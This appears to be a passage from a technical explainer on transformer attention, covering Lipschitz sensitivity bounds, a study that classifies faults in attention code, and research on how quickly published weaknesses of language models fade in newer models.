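Standard attention multiplies inputs by each other to get its scores, so its sensitivity depends on how large the inputs are. Suppose three tokens hold the single numbers $t$, $c$ and $-c$, and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The first token's scores are $t^2$, $tc$ and $-tc$. At $t = 0$, all three weights are 1/3 and its output is 0. If $t$ rises to 0.0001, the output rises to 0.0067 when $c = 10$ and to 0.667 when $c = 100$. The layer magnifies this change 67 times in the first case and 6,667 times in the second, and the factor grows without limit as $c$ increases.

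The factor is finite if the inputs have a maximum size. Luo cites a bound for $n$ tokens whose values stay within a distance $R$ of zero:

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}$$

Here $W_V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. If both have size 1, the bound for 1,000 tokens is about 122 at $R = 1$ and about 11,000 at $R = 10$. The actual sensitivity may be far lower, but a certificate has to be based on the bound.

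Transformers normally apply layer normalisation, which limits the size of the attention layer's inputs but can itself magnify tiny changes. It turns (−0.0001, 0.0001) into (−1, 1) and (0.0001, −0.0001) into (1, −1), so a change of size 0.00028 becomes one of size 2.83. Software adds a small constant to the divisor, which keeps the magnification finite, but it can still be very large.

Several designs replace the sensitive parts. One scores each query and key by their negative squared distance instead of their dot product. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but the bound on it grows with the length of the input. LipsFormer, a more thorough redesign, computes scores from the angle between query and key and normalises only by subtracting the mean. It also scales down what each block adds to its input, because these additions can raise the constant.

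These changes have mainly helped to stabilise training. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Certificates for text also need a different measure of distance, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.14. One method for text classifiers other than transformers counts edits instead and certifies that inserting, deleting or replacing a given number of characters can't change the label.

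### Faults in attention code

Implementation errors can cause even a sound architecture to fail. *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines 555 real faults from 96 projects, collected from GitHub, Hugging Face and Stack Overflow posts written between 2021 and 2024. The BERT fault with outdated token positions is one of them. About 20% were general programming errors, and 28% fitted existing categories of deep-learning faults. The remaining 292 involved parts found only in attention-based networks.

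| Part of the attention code | Share of the 292 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masks that block certain tokens | 25.0% | Applying the mask after softmax instead of before |
| Queries, keys, values and heads | 21.9% | Dividing numbers among the heads incorrectly |
| Optimised attention code | 18.5% | Using code that the processor doesn't support |
| Score calculation | 13.0% | Forgetting to divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ |
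| Token positions | 11.6% | Calculating a position incorrectly |
| Stored keys and values | 7.9% | One processor reading outdated values |
| Choice of attention type | 2.1% | A default setting that disables a model's special form of attention |

In 63.8% of these faults, the program crashed or showed some other obvious error. Another 21.9% caused wrong results or slowed the program without warning, and 14.2% appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. The most common single cause, at 16.5%, was an error in creating a mask.

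Some silent faults are easy to detect with the right check. For example, if three attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the software deletes the first after softmax, the other two sum to only 0.33. Jahan and colleagues suggest checking that each token's weights sum to one, that masks have the right shape, and that no token attends to padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. Their four diagnostic rules together cover a third of the attention-specific faults.

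Most of these faults are coding errors, in which the program departs from the intended formula, rather than weaknesses of attention. If a developer forgets to divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$, scores for 64-dimensional queries are eight times too large, and correcting one line fixes them. But even correctly coded softmax attention has weights that sum to one and spread out over long inputs, and only a different formula can change that. Rounding failures fall between coding errors and weaknesses of the formula. Flash attention follows the right formula in exact arithmetic, but some versions still made training collapse in bfloat16.

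Symptoms alone often don't show whether a problem comes from the implementation or the architecture. A faulty mask can make a model concentrate its attention on a few tokens, but so can an attention sink in a correctly implemented model. Comparing the output with that of a simple, high-precision implementation of the same formula can distinguish the two cases.

The study can't show how common inherent weaknesses are. Its GitHub sample includes only closed issues that developers had confirmed and resolved, and a patch can't resolve a limit of the architecture's formula. The study also leaves out silent faults that nobody noticed.

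### How long a weakness lasts

Published weaknesses of language models often disappear in newer models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

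| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long inputs |
| Weakened | 17 | Invented software package names, susceptibility to prompts that bypass safety rules |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models preferring their own answers when they act as judges |

In one 2023 case, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invented any when given the same prompts. Whether a finding has expired depends on the overall trend, so an expired finding can still hold for particular models.

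The expired effects lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*. One effect, excessive reasoning on simple sums, lasted only a month and a half. The average excludes effects that haven't disappeared, so it understates how long a typical finding stays true. Two years after publication, about 60% of the effects were still noticeable.

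The study tested models' behaviour, which can change separately from their architecture. Models now find facts in the middle of long inputs much more reliably, but causal masking and residual connections still give positions unequal influence in an untrained transformer. A theorem about an architecture stays true as long as its assumptions hold, but it can lose practical importance when training compensates for the weakness or developers switch to another design. The weakened findings include some that Queen and Zou call structural limits, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A".

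Evaluations also tend to cover models that are already old when the results are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when the evaluation appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the evaluations covered models that were at least a year old. A developer who reads that a model has some weakness will therefore often need to repeat the test on the version they plan to use.
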